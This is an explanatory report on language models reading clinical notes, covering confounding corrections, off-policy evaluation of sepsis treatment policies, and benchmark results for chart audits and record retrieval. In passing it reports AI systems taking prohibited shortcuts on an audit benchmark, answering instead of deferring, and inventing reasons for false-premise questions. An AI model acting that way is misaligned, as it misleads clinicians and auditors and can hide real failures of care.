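Software given only the bottom row will estimate that the drug cuts deaths by 18 percentage points. With data from a million patients, the estimate would be more precise but just as wrong. Even if the drug killed five in every 100 people who took it, it would still appear to save 13 in every 100.

Now suppose the notes record frailty, and a language model identifies frail patients from them with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The hospital splits the patients by the model's classification and compares treated with untreated patients within each group.

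| Model's reading | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 130 | 40 (30.8%) | 370 | 145 (39.2%) | 8.4 points |
| Not frail | 370 | 40 (10.8%) | 130 | 25 (19.2%) | 8.4 points |

Almost half of the false benefit remains because, among patients the model labels frail, the treated group is still healthier. Of the 130 treated patients with that label, 40 are not frail, compared with only 10 of the 370 untreated patients. A model that most people would call accurate can therefore leave enough bias to make a useless drug look worth prescribing. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, the false benefit would be 4.8 points, and with 99% it would be 1.1.

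### Sepsis treatment and off-policy evaluation

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the series of actions that earns the most total reward. In a hospital, the actions might be drug doses and the reward might be survival. Since the system can't experiment on patients, it learns from records of what doctors did. A well-known early example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Newer systems that learn from the same kind of records have the same difficulty.

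Before anyone uses such a system, its developers need to estimate how patients would fare if they followed its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from patients whose doctors followed a different policy. One standard method, importance sampling, computes a ratio for each decision in a patient's record:

ρ = (probability that the new policy takes this action) / (probability that the doctors take it, given the recorded history)

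The method multiplies the ratios for all of a patient's decisions and weights the patient's outcome by the product. Patients whose care matched the new policy therefore get more weight.

The frailty example has only one decision. Suppose the new policy is to treat everyone. According to the fields, doctors treat half of all patients, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient gets 0. The estimate is 80 × 2 = 160 deaths per 1,000 patients, but the true figure is 250. If the record included frailty, the weights would be 1/0.2 = 5 for frail patients and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the others, and the estimate would be 40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 250.

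The method therefore assumes sequential ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how they would fare under each option. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that this assumption almost always fails when the data come from people whose decision rule is unknown. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and usually nobody enters either as coded data. Many emergency patients with sepsis have no earlier record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure can also delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while separately raising the risk of death.

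A long series of decisions makes the bias much worse, because the ratios multiply. If each ratio is 10% too high, a patient's weight after 20 decisions is 6.7 times what it should be. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions even when the hidden fact only slightly influences each one.

The method gives more useful results when it assumes that the hidden fact affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly the hidden fact can influence that decision, and the method calculates the best and worst results consistent with that limit. In simulations of sepsis and autism care, this showed which comparisons between policies hidden confounding could overturn. The work shows that a good score from off-policy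 evaluation is weak evidence that advice like the AI Clinician's is good, but because the patients were simulated, it does not show that the AI Clinician's advice was bad.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, allow hidden facts to affect every decision, but only if those facts are "memoryless". Roughly, a hidden fact may depend on the patient's current recorded state, but must not carry over from earlier by any other route. Under some technical conditions, analysts can check this by testing whether older records help predict the patient's next state when the current state is already known. A patient's history and socioeconomic status fail the condition because they persist. If such facts are the main worry and the data fail the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own bounds and recommend richer measurement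 or a more complex kind of model. Frailty, a past bleed and a standing refusal all persist too, and for those, richer measurement could mean reading the notes.

The analyst also has to decide how strong the hidden confounding could plausibly be. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing it with recorded facts. In lung cancer prevention, for example, a hidden fact is very unlikely to matter more than the patient's recorded smoking status. But this comparison assumes the smoking record is right, and in the Boston data described earlier, the tobacco field missed nearly a quarter of known smokers.

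### Correcting for the reader's mistakes

If the hospital knows how often its reader is wrong, it can work backwards from the readings to the true numbers. In the frailty example, the model called 130 of the 500 treated patients frail. If F of them really are frail, then

0.9F + 0.1(500 − F) = 130

which gives F = 100. Of the 80 treated patients who died, the model called 40 frail, and the same equation with 80 and 40 in place of 500 and 130 gives 40 frail deaths. The death rate among treated frail patients is therefore 40 out of 100. Repeating the steps for the untreated gives 160 out of 400, which is also 40%, and the false benefit disappears. When the hidden fact has more than two values, the error rates form a matrix and the analyst multiplies by its inverse. The arithmetic resembles the correction of a single measured rate, which a later section covers.

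*Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (Lee and Wood-Doughty, 2024) examines whether an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, reduces deaths within 28 days among intensive-care patients with sepsis. Earlier researchers had adjusted for 39 recorded facts and reported odds ratios from 0.64 to 0.84, where a figure below 1 means lower odds of death with the scan. They had not adjusted for smoking, which was missing from the structured fields and could affect both the decision to scan and the risk of death.

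Lee and Wood-Doughty trained a language model on 398 notes that lung specialists had labeled as past smoker, current smoker, non-smoker or unknown, and measured its errors on another 101. Its accuracy was 86%, but most of the test notes belonged to the easy "unknown" category. The model correctly classified 26 of the 38 notes with a known smoking status, but only four of the 11 current smokers. After the correction, the odds ratio for the scan was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.98.

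That is closer to no effect than any of the earlier estimates, but as Lee and Wood-Doughty acknowledge, the comparison can't show whether smoking was a confounder. The earlier estimates already differed by 0.20 depending on the statistical method, so the new method alone could explain the change. Most of the uncertainty also came from the test set, which had only 101 notes. Resampling only those notes gave an interval of 0.77 to 0.98, while resampling only the sepsis patients gave 0.87 to 0.90.

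The correction depends on four assumptions:

1. The reader makes errors at the same rates on the new notes as on the labeled ones.
2. Its errors don't depend on the treatment, the outcome or the other recorded facts.
3. The error matrix has an inverse, which rules out a reader that only guesses.
4. There are no other hidden confounders.

The frailty example shows how much the first two assumptions matter. If the reader's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% but the hospital believes they are 95%, the "corrected" benefit is 5.3 points instead of zero. The second assumption is also doubtful, because a doctor who withholds a drug because of frailty has more reason to write "frail" than one who prescribes it. Suppose sensitivity is 95% for untreated patients and 70% for treated ones. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, so measuring it on a random sample of notes would not reveal the problem.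 But the correction would make the useless drug appear to *increase* deaths by 5.9 points.

Another problem with the smoking study is that its correction treats "unknown" as a fourth smoking status. The model put about a quarter of the sepsis patients in that category, although each of them either smoked or didn't, whatever their notes contained.

### Two readings of the same fact

Sometimes nobody can label any notes, perhaps for privacy reasons, and the error rates are unknown. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) proposes reading the hidden fact from the notes twice. Its motivating case compares clot-busting drugs with blood thinners after a stroke, when atrial fibrillation affects the outcome but is missing from the structured fields. The paper proves that adjusting for a single imperfect reading generally leaves bias, as it did in the frailty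 example.

With two readings, W and Z, the analyst looks for a function h that gives a risk of death for each treatment a, each value of W and each set of recorded facts c. The function has to reproduce the observed death rates among patients grouped by treatment and by Z:

E[Y | a, z, c] = Σ h(a, w, c) p(w | a, z, c), summed over w

Here Y is the outcome. The analyst then averages h over all the patients, whichever treatment they had:

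E[Y | do(a)] = Σ h(a, w, c) p(w, c), summed over w and c

This is the proximal g-formula, and do(a) means that everyone receives treatment a. In the frailty example, with two separate readings that are each 90% accurate, h is 43.75% for patients whom W calls frail and 6.25% for the others, with or without the drug. These values are more extreme than the true rates of 40% and 10%, which makes up for the misreadings. Half of the patients fall into each group, so the formula correctly predicts a 25% death rate whether everyone takes the drug or nobody does, without anyone having to find out who was really frail.

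The two readings must meet strict conditions. They must have nothing in common apart from the hidden fact and the recorded ones, so that a mistake in W doesn't make the same mistake in Z more likely. W must not depend on the treatment, Z must not depend on the outcome, and both must carry information about the hidden fact. Chen and colleagues try to satisfy these conditions by using only notes written before treatment, taking the readings from two kinds of note (such as a nursing note and an echocardiogram report), and using two different language models. They also check how strongly the readings are associated, and stop if the association looks wrong.

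In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the latter built from real notes, the estimates had low bias when the readings passed this check and were often biased when they failed it. But nobody can test the conditions directly without knowing the hidden fact. A nurse who has read the doctor's note may repeat its mistake, which would break the independence. The basic method also assumes that notes only record events and do not influence care. That seems unrealistic for the invented patient with the stomach bleed, because the next doctor might well read the note and decide not to prescribe warfarin.

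### Full facts in training, only text at use

A hospital or insurer may have good structured data for training a system but only a written description when using it. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, give the example of a medical chatbot trained on detailed histories and laboratory results, to which a patient types only "I feel dizzy". A model trained to predict outcomes from such descriptions alone would be biased, because they leave out facts that influenced the treatment.

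Their method has three stages:

1. Estimate the treatment's effect on the training patients using the full facts.
2. Have a language model write the description that each of those patients might have given.
3. Train a model to predict the estimated effects from the generated descriptions.

Someone who types "I feel dizzy" then gets the average effect among patients who would describe themselves that way. The answer is less tailored to the individual than one based on the full facts, but the missing facts don't bias it. In the frailty example, the first stage would find no effect in either group, so the answer would be zero for any description, however vague.

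For this method to work, the training data must have a field for every confounder, and patients with the same facts must have had some chance of receiving either treatment. The generated descriptions must also resemble what real patients write. Ma and colleagues report that their experiments support the method. It could help a hospital that pays staff to read notes for the training data but can't afford to do so for every later patient.

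### Confounders from general knowledge

The methods above all use text about the patient, or data that includes the confounder. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses neither. A language model looks at the recorded variables, proposes a confounder that might be missing, and guesses its value for each patient from the other facts, the treatment and the outcome. In the paper's example, the model proposes economic status and infers that patients who had timely surgery and recovered despite a bad scan are probably rich, and that those who had no surgery or did badly are probably poor.

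The paper reports significantly better estimates of treatment effects on several datasets. But the guesses add no new observations of the patient, and they can be circular. If a model guessed that every patient who died had been frail, adjusting for its guess would make any drug look useless, even one that worked. The check on the guesses, which tests whether treatment is still related to outcomes after the adjustment, has a similar weakness because the same language model supplies the outcomes that patients would have had under the other treatment. General knowledge is better suited to suggesting which facts to look for in the notes.

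### Does adding text change the answer?

Randomized trials can be used to check treatment comparisons based on medical records, because random assignment removes confounding. Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, compared treatments for 1,822 prostate cancer patients and 749 lung cancer patients at Stanford. They took the most frequent terms in the notes, selected those that predicted both treatment and survival, and added them to the structured data. The figures below are hazard ratios for death, where a number above 1 means patients who had surgery died at a higher rate.

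| Comparison | Fields only | Fields plus words from notes | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation, prostate | 2.51 | 1.54 | No significant difference in a trial |
| Surgery or monitoring, prostate | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.93 in the same trial |
| Surgery or radiation, lung | 0.39 | 0.54 | About equal, by clinical judgment |

Estimates for radiation versus monitoring in prostate cancer also moved toward the trial's result, but ended further from it than the estimate for surgery versus monitoring. The lung cancer estimate still strongly favors surgery, but its benchmark is weak because the trial evidence covered only 58 patients.

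In the surgery comparisons for prostate cancer, the words "bladder" and "urothelial" (referring to the lining of the bladder) made the difference. Doctors had found some of the men's prostate cancer while operating on them for bladder cancer or other bladder problems. These men tended to be older and sicker, which made prostate surgery look deadly. The structured data in this comparison covered only age, race, ethnicity, tumor stage and grade, and year of diagnosis. Bladder cancer has diagnosis codes, so a fuller set of codes might have removed much of the bias without any notes.

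Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*, linked Medicare claims to Boston hospital records and compared drugs in three groups of 17,000 to 27,000 older patients. They first used the codes to estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, and used the score to weight patients so that those on one drug resembled those on the other. They then added tens of thousands of words and two-word phrases from the notes to the codes.

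| Comparison and outcome | Expected hazard ratio | Unadjusted | Variables chosen by researchers | Plus all codes | Plus words from notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low dose of an acid-reducing drug, stomach or bowel bleeding | About 1 | 2.77 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| ACE inhibitor or beta-blocker, high potassium | Closer to 1 than unadjusted | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller or opioid, kidney injury | Above 1 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

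Adding words from the notes barely changed the estimates, although the words helped predict the doctors' choices. In the comparison of doses, adding them raised the AUC for predicting which dose a patient received from 0.72 to 0.77. Most of the information in the words about the choice of drug was apparently either irrelevant to the outcome or already in the codes. More advanced language tools did no better than simple words and phrases.

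An older Dutch study had a similar result. *Generating and evaluating a propensity model using textual features* (Afzal, Masclee and colleagues, 2019) compared the risk of upper digestive tract bleeding between two kinds of painkiller among 482,580 new users. The hazard ratio was 0.50 before adjustment and 0.36 after matching on age alone. Matching on thousands of words from the records and adjusting for age and sex gave 0.31 or 0.35, depending on how the researchers chose the words. All the confidence intervals were very wide, so it's unclear which estimate is best.

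Notes seem to have mattered more in a 2026 study of the asthma drug montelukast and psychiatric side effects. In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, the estimated risk moved toward no effect as the researchers added first structured hospital records and then notes to insurance claims. But they also found many more psychiatric events in the notes, so better adjustment for confounders can't explain the whole change. Errors in counting outcomes can by themselves move an estimate toward no effect. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) model this for a lung side effect of cancer drugs.

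Confounding can remain even if adding text to the adjustment changes the estimate only slightly. In the painkiller comparison by Wyss and colleagues, anti-inflammatory drugs still appeared to protect the kidneys, with a hazard ratio of 0.81, although earlier research suggests that these drugs damage the kidneys. Doctors tend to give patients with kidney disease opioids instead, and the adjustment still missed something about those patients. Perhaps the doctors never wrote it down, or perhaps it was in the notes but the software, which mostly recorded whether a word or phrase appeared, missed it. The researchers did not try a large language model, which might have shown which explanation was right.

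## How language models read notes and how accurate they are

A language model can report a refusal or a past bleed only if the software around it supplies the sentence that records that fact. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot system at the University of California San Diego in enough detail to show where such a fact can get lost.

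### From the record to a verdict

The system handles SEP-1, a CMS measure of whether hospitals give patients with severe sepsis the required tests and treatments on time. SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so one late antibiotic fails the whole case. Deciding whether a case passes takes 63 steps, which people called abstractors normally do by reading the chart. In San Diego, an outside company provides the abstractors, and nurses and a physician then review their decisions.

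The pilot system works in five stages:

1. It downloads the patient's notes and fields, such as laboratory results, vital signs and drug orders.
2. When a step needs information from the notes, it cuts them into pieces of 1,000 characters, each sharing 50 characters with the next.
3. It turns the question and every piece into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier, and keeps the six pieces closest to the question.
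4. It puts those six pieces into a prompt for a language model, SOLAR 10.7B, with CMS's instructions for that step and some worked examples. The model reasons through the question and answers in a fixed format.
5. Fixed rules combine the model's answers with facts computed from the fields, such as signs of organ failure, and sort the case into pass, fail or outside the measure.

The invented patient's refusal could get lost at any of these stages. The software might never download the note. It might also split the note between the doctor's remark about her warfarin and her refusal to restart it. The piece with the refusal could then lack the drug's name and might not match a question about anticoagulants closely enough to rank in the top six. Six pieces hold at most 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, so the model receives very little of a long record, and it may misread that part. Even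 if it reads the refusal correctly, the refusal will have no effect if none of the fixed steps checks for it.

One step in SEP-1 is to check whether the patient or a representative refused a blood draw, intravenous fluids or intravenous antibiotics. The abstractors answered yes for three of the 56 patients who reached that step, and the system's answers there never led to a different verdict. This is encouraging, but three refusals are too few to show how often the system would miss one.

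### Agreement on 90 of 100 cases

Boussina and colleagues ran the system on 100 cases that the hospital had reported to CMS between January and May 2022. Its result matched the abstractors' in 90. The physician who chairs the hospital's sepsis committee reviewed the other ten and agreed with the system in four. The abstractors had overlooked a clear record of a suspected infection in two of those four, and had not counted an abnormal laboratory result as organ failure in the other two.

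Three of the system's six errors occurred because it had not retrieved the relevant fields, such as blood pressure readings from a tube in an artery. The researchers added those fields afterward. In the other three, the system misinterpreted the notes. In one case, a patient was having palliative radiotherapy, which treats a tumor to relieve symptoms, and the model concluded that the patient was receiving comfort measures only. Someone who has radiotherapy for pain may still want antibiotics for sepsis. CMS's question covers "comfort measures only, palliative care, or another inclusion term", so the word "palliative" may have caused the mistake. Answering yes removes the patient from the measure, so nobody would judge that patient's sepsis care.

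If the physician was right about these ten cases, and the system and the abstractors were both right about the other 90, the system was correct in 94 cases and the abstractors in 96. The physician checked a random tenth of the 90 and agreed with the shared verdict every time. The hospital's score would have been 48.7% (19 of 39) with the system's verdicts and 42.1% (16 of 38) with the abstractors', but with so few patients that difference means little.

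Two readers can agree often by luck if most cases get the same verdict. The abstractors placed 62 cases outside the measure, failed 22 and passed 16, while the system's figures were 61, 20 and 19. If both had handed out verdicts at random in these proportions, the share of cases on which they agreed would have been about

0.62 × 0.61 + 0.22 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.19 = 0.45

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

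κ = (0.90 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) = 0.82

For comparison, Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three reviewers at three hospitals judged whether SEP-1 cases passed, with a kappa of 0.39. The reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases on when sepsis began. If verdicts were split as they were in San Diego, a kappa of 0.39 would mean agreement on about 67 of 100 cases.

The two kappas come from different cases and different kinds of comparison, so they don't show that the system is twice as reliable as a person. The system had to match one hospital's final answers, which had already been through several reviews, while the human reviewers came from different hospitals. Because agreement between the human reviewers was low, the system's 90% score might also have been quite different if another hospital's abstractors had supplied the reference verdicts.

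### Newer models on chart audits

SOLAR 10.7B dates from 2023 and was small enough to run on a single graphics card. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 750 audit questions about real hospital patients. SEP-1 was one of the standards the models had to apply. Each model searched the fields and notes itself and looked up the relevant policy, instead of receiving six pieces of text. It could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

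The 16 systems answered correctly in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Their scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers also required that they had not taken a prohibited shortcut. Every system was more likely to answer when it should have deferred than to defer when it should have answered.

These scores are lower than the San Diego system's, but the tests aren't comparable because Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many cases with missing or conflicting evidence. For the same reason, the scores do not estimate performance on a hospital's usual mix of cases. The reference verdicts are also uncertain because they came from a vote among three systems, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These systems had the full marking criteria and were unanimous on 556 of the 750 cases. Clinicians decided the 11 cases with a three-way split and reviewed a sample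 of the others. A newer model that rightly disagreed with two of the three systems would usually have been marked wrong.

### False positives in a drug-safety study

How much a reading error matters depends on what people do with the answers. Larghero and colleagues studied this for interstitial lung disease, a potentially fatal side effect of some cancer drugs. They took 309 cancer patients at Mass General Brigham who had a diagnosis code for the disease, and two lung specialists decided which of them really had it. Twelve open models then classified the patients from insurance claims, notes or both, with no training for the task. The researchers compared the models with 20 published algorithms that use claims alone.

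The patient counts below are calculated from the percentages in the study.

| Reader | Input | Patients flagged | Real cases among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest algorithm | Claims | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claims | 49 | 44 | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Claims and notes | 75 | 75 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Notes | 152 | 120 | 78.9% |
| Algorithm 4 | Claims | 158 | 102 | 64.6% |

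Much of the improvement came without notes. Using the same kind of claims data, Qwen3-8B found 44 real cases, compared with 13 for the strictest algorithm, at a slightly higher positive predictive value. Qwen3-14B found 75 using both claims and notes. By this rough count, half of the 62 extra cases came from reading the claims better. The other half came when notes were added, but a larger model was also used.

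Every patient Qwen3-14B flagged was a real case, but it flagged only 24.3% of the patients (its "yield" in the study). Qwen3-32B found 120 real cases from notes alone, so Qwen3-14B must have missed at least 45. If the fact were a past bleed, and a hospital restarted an anticoagulant in every patient the model had not flagged, more than a third of the patients with a past bleed would get the drug.

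A drug-safety study can still work despite those misses. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug and 100,000 do not, and 300 of the first group and 100 of the second develop the disease. A reader that misses half the cases but produces no false positives reports 150 and 50, still a ratio of three to one. A reader that finds every case but also wrongly flags 1,000 people in each group reports 1,300 and 1,100, a ratio of about 1.2. The false positives are equally common in both groups, so they hide most of the relative difference.

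Larghero and colleagues projected what a study would find with each method if the true odds ratio were 3.0. It would find an odds ratio of 1.07, or almost no effect, with Algorithm 4, and 2.67 with Qwen3-14B reading both claims and notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 27,200 patients with the algorithm and 591 with the model. The model's figure is still below 3.0, perhaps because the model missed some cases, or because 75 correct flags are too few to rule out a small rate of false ones.

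The projection may underestimate the algorithm's accuracy. Among the 309 patients, about 65% of its flags were correct. If the same were true of people not taking the drug, every 100 flags in that group would include 65 real cases and 35 false positives. Tripling the real cases would give 230 flags in an equally large group on the drug, a ratio of 2.3. False positives would have to outnumber real cases many times over to bring the estimate down to 1.07. That could happen if the error rate measured in these patients also applied to a whole population in which the disease is rare, but all 309 already had a code for the disease, and a claims algorithm would probably flag very few people without one.

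Because the study included only patients with a code, it also could not find anyone whose lung disease appears only in the notes. It shows that language models are good at weeding out wrong codes, but it did not test whether they can fill in missing ones.

### Missed conditions and false alarms

In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding conditions from notes alone. They gave 46 models the same 380 notes from two American hospitals and asked whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, one at a time. The study came out in November 2026, but the models it tested are old. The commercial ones were GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

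The researchers ranked the models by F1, a single score that combines sensitivity (S) and positive predictive value (P):

F1 = 2SP/(S + P)

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, at 72.5%, and GPT-4 was close behind at 70.3%, but the two models made different kinds of errors. For every 100 conditions that the human readers had marked, Llama 3.3 70B found 76 and added about 33 that the readers had not marked. GPT-4 found fewer, 61, but also added fewer, about 12.

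A hospital that wants to catch exceptions before software starts a drug should probably prefer Llama 3.3 70B, because a false alarm leads to a chart check, while a missed exception could lead to a bleed. If the hospital is deciding which failures to excuse, GPT-4 is better, because a false exception can hide a real lapse in care. The newer open models tended to raise fewer false alarms but miss more exceptions. From Qwen 2 72B to Qwen 2.5 72B, positive predictive value rose from 76.7% to 80.9%, but sensitivity fell from 68.5% to 58.4%.

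Very small models often answer yes to almost every question. A Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters found every condition, but only 15% of its positive answers were right. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with a chart review of 10,659 adults at a hospital in Calgary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed a milder version of the same problem, with a sensitivity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 40%.

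Accuracy also varied by condition. For hypertension, the GPT and Claude models had an F1 of about 93%. For drug abuse, a label only nine patients had, they scored about 77% and the open models averaged under 20%. A hospital would therefore need to test a model on the particular fact it wants the model to find.

Some of the apparent errors in this benchmark may not be errors. A medical student labeled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labeled the other's. A senior radiologist supervised them, but no two people labeled the same note, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. The prompt also didn't tell the models whether to count past conditions. Data that staff enter routinely can be wrong about as often as a model is. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a radiation oncology study, a model disagreed in 8.6%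 of cases with specific values that staff had entered. Reviewers then found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries were wrong.

### Sicker patients

The Charlson Comorbidity Index adds up points for age and chronic illnesses such as diabetes and kidney disease. Researchers use it to predict deaths and often to reduce confounding by adjusting for how sick patients were at the start. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) had 17 models calculate the index for 200 patients at an orthopedic hospital in Zurich. The models received each patient's age group and a list of diagnoses that doctors had written in German, not full notes. Some runs also included scoring guidelines.

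Equal numbers of patients were in each of four classes of fitness for surgery, from I (healthy) to IV (severe, life-threatening illness). The table shows the share of patients for whom the model's score exactly matched the consensus of three human raters.

| Class | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with guidelines | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| II | 92% | 86% | 86% | 92% |
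| III | 62% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| IV | 46% | 34% | 36% | 56% |

The decline is partly arithmetic, because a severely ill patient has many conditions to score and one mistake makes the total wrong. If a reader were right about each condition 95% of the time, it would score two conditions correctly about 90% of the time, but ten conditions only about 60% of the time. Of the 50 healthiest patients, 43 were under 50, so the right answer for most of them was probably zero. Exact match is also a strict measure, because it counts an error of one point the same as an error of five. The human raters agreed less on sicker patients too, with agreement falling from 1 (perfect) in class I to 0.88 in class IV.

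Borcard and colleagues reviewed the cases in which the models and the consensus differed. GPT-5 without guidelines differed from the consensus in 51 cases. The reviewers judged the model right in 17 and the original consensus right in 22. The other 12 had no single right answer, for example because the list included kidney failure but not its severity. The researchers conclude that the quality of the records limits accuracy more than the models' reasoning does, but their breakdown only partly supports this. Unclear lists accounted for 22% to 32% of the differences, while mistakes in applying the scoring rules accounted for 42% to 58%.

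The drop in accuracy also undermines the corrections described in the previous section. Severely ill patients are more likely to die, so if a reader makes most of its mistakes on them, its errors depend on the outcome.

### Records with hundreds of notes

Each test so far gave a model one note, one list or a single hospital stay, or was reported with little detail about the length of the record. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. Its 508 questions are ones a doctor might have when admitting the patient. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the notes, and physicians checked them.

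With as many recent notes as would fit in its input, Claude Opus 4.7 reported 78% of the facts in the reference answers, the best result of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 73% and GPT-5.4 reported 72%. The models rarely made things up, and in a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the answers were true to the record. The main problem was missing facts, which a doctor can't easily notice because an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

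Some of the omissions may be harmless, since the score counts every fact equally. Many questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation. Cahoon and colleagues scored answers to 87 of the questions against the valid interpretation that best fit each answer, and the share of facts found rose by 12 percentage points on average.

The models did worse when the answer was spread over several visits. When they were given recent notes, the share of facts they found was 12 points lower on these questions than on questions with a single source. Searching the record didn't narrow the gap, which was 13 points when software picked passages by embedding, as in San Diego, and 20 points when the model ran its own keyword searches.

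Searching helped models find old facts. For 63 questions, the oldest necessary fact lay more than 180,000 tokens (words or parts of words) back. On these questions, the share of facts found fell by 16 to 25 points for models that received only recent notes, but did not fall significantly for models that searched. In one case, GPT-5.4 could not describe how doctors had planned to manage a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, because the note was too old to fit in its input.

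Errors with dates occurred even when the text did fit. When asked about a patient's latest urinary infection, Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions and did not name the bacterium responsible. It answered correctly when software first narrowed the record to the most relevant passages. Copied text probably makes such errors more likely, because an old finding can reappear in later notes as if it were new.

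Accuracy can also drop suddenly when records exceed a model's input limit. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest. Llama-Poro-2-70B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records, though all under 27,000 tokens, exceeded its input limit.

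The accuracy gap between one visit and several looks much larger in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), where GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about a single hospital admission but only 39.9% of those that needed several. The test uses artificial conversations between a doctor and a patient, which a language model generated from the records of 100 real patients who averaged about 30 admissions each. Many of the harder questions are about how often something happened or how it changed over time.

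The invented patient's refusal is a simpler kind of fact, since one sentence in one note records it. But a reader also has to know whether the refusal still stands. The patient might have changed her mind a year later, and the reader would have to check every later note to find out.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used the same conversations to test four small open models on questions that included the reasons for care decisions. One question asks why doctors withheld a patient's Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, after a procedure. The reason was that the site of a drainage tube might have bled. When software searched the record for relevant passages and extracted facts, the models gave the right reason for 71% to 91% of such decisions, compared with 44% to 67% when they had only the most recent text. This is useful for software that looks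 for exceptions, because even small models can usually explain a decision if they receive the right passage.

### Reasons that the notes do not contain

The notes often contain no reason, as with about 40% of the missing statin prescriptions described earlier. The model should then report that none was found, and the clinic should still count as having failed.

Akinrele and colleagues included questions with a false premise. The correct response was to say that the record did not support an answer. With the search method that worked best on ordinary questions, the four models did this 31% of the time on average. When the software supplied as much of the record as would fit, they did it 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 did far better in the original *MedLoCoMo* test, at 90.2%.

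Suppose a hospital asks a language model why each of 100 patients is not taking a drug, and the notes for 40 of them give no reason. At their test rates, GPT-5.1 would supply a false reason for about four of those 40, and the small models would do so for about 28 on average. Each false reason could excuse a real failure of care. The rates in practice might be lower, because the test questions were written to tempt models into answering. Asking first whether the notes contain a reason might also help, since "why" assumes that there is one.

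When a question is fair, language models draw wrong conclusions from notes more often than they make things up. In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 14 questions about each of 56 notes in English, Spanish or Italian. Two physicians at each hospital checked the answers, and both accepted 79% of them. In 47 of the 80 answers that both rejected, GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion or failed to draw an obvious one. In 23 it overlooked something in the note, and in ten it made something up. Nine of those ten were illogical statements about whether a patient's age was within a range.

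Ordinary text matching can catch some of the reasons that models invent. Mukherjee and colleagues had each model quote its evidence, then used text matching to check whether the quotation was in the note. The same check would catch a made-up sentence about a patient declining warfarin, but it would not have caught the error in San Diego, because the patient really was having palliative radiotherapy.

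## What notes leave out or get wrong

Even a language model that never misread a word could report only what someone had written. Staff may record a fact about a patient in a coded field, record it only in a note, or not record it at all. Suppose 100 patients have declined an anticoagulant, and staff coded 20 of the refusals and mentioned another 50 only in notes. The model would raise the number of refusals that software can use from 20 to 70, but the other 30 patients would still count as failures of care because nobody recorded their refusals.

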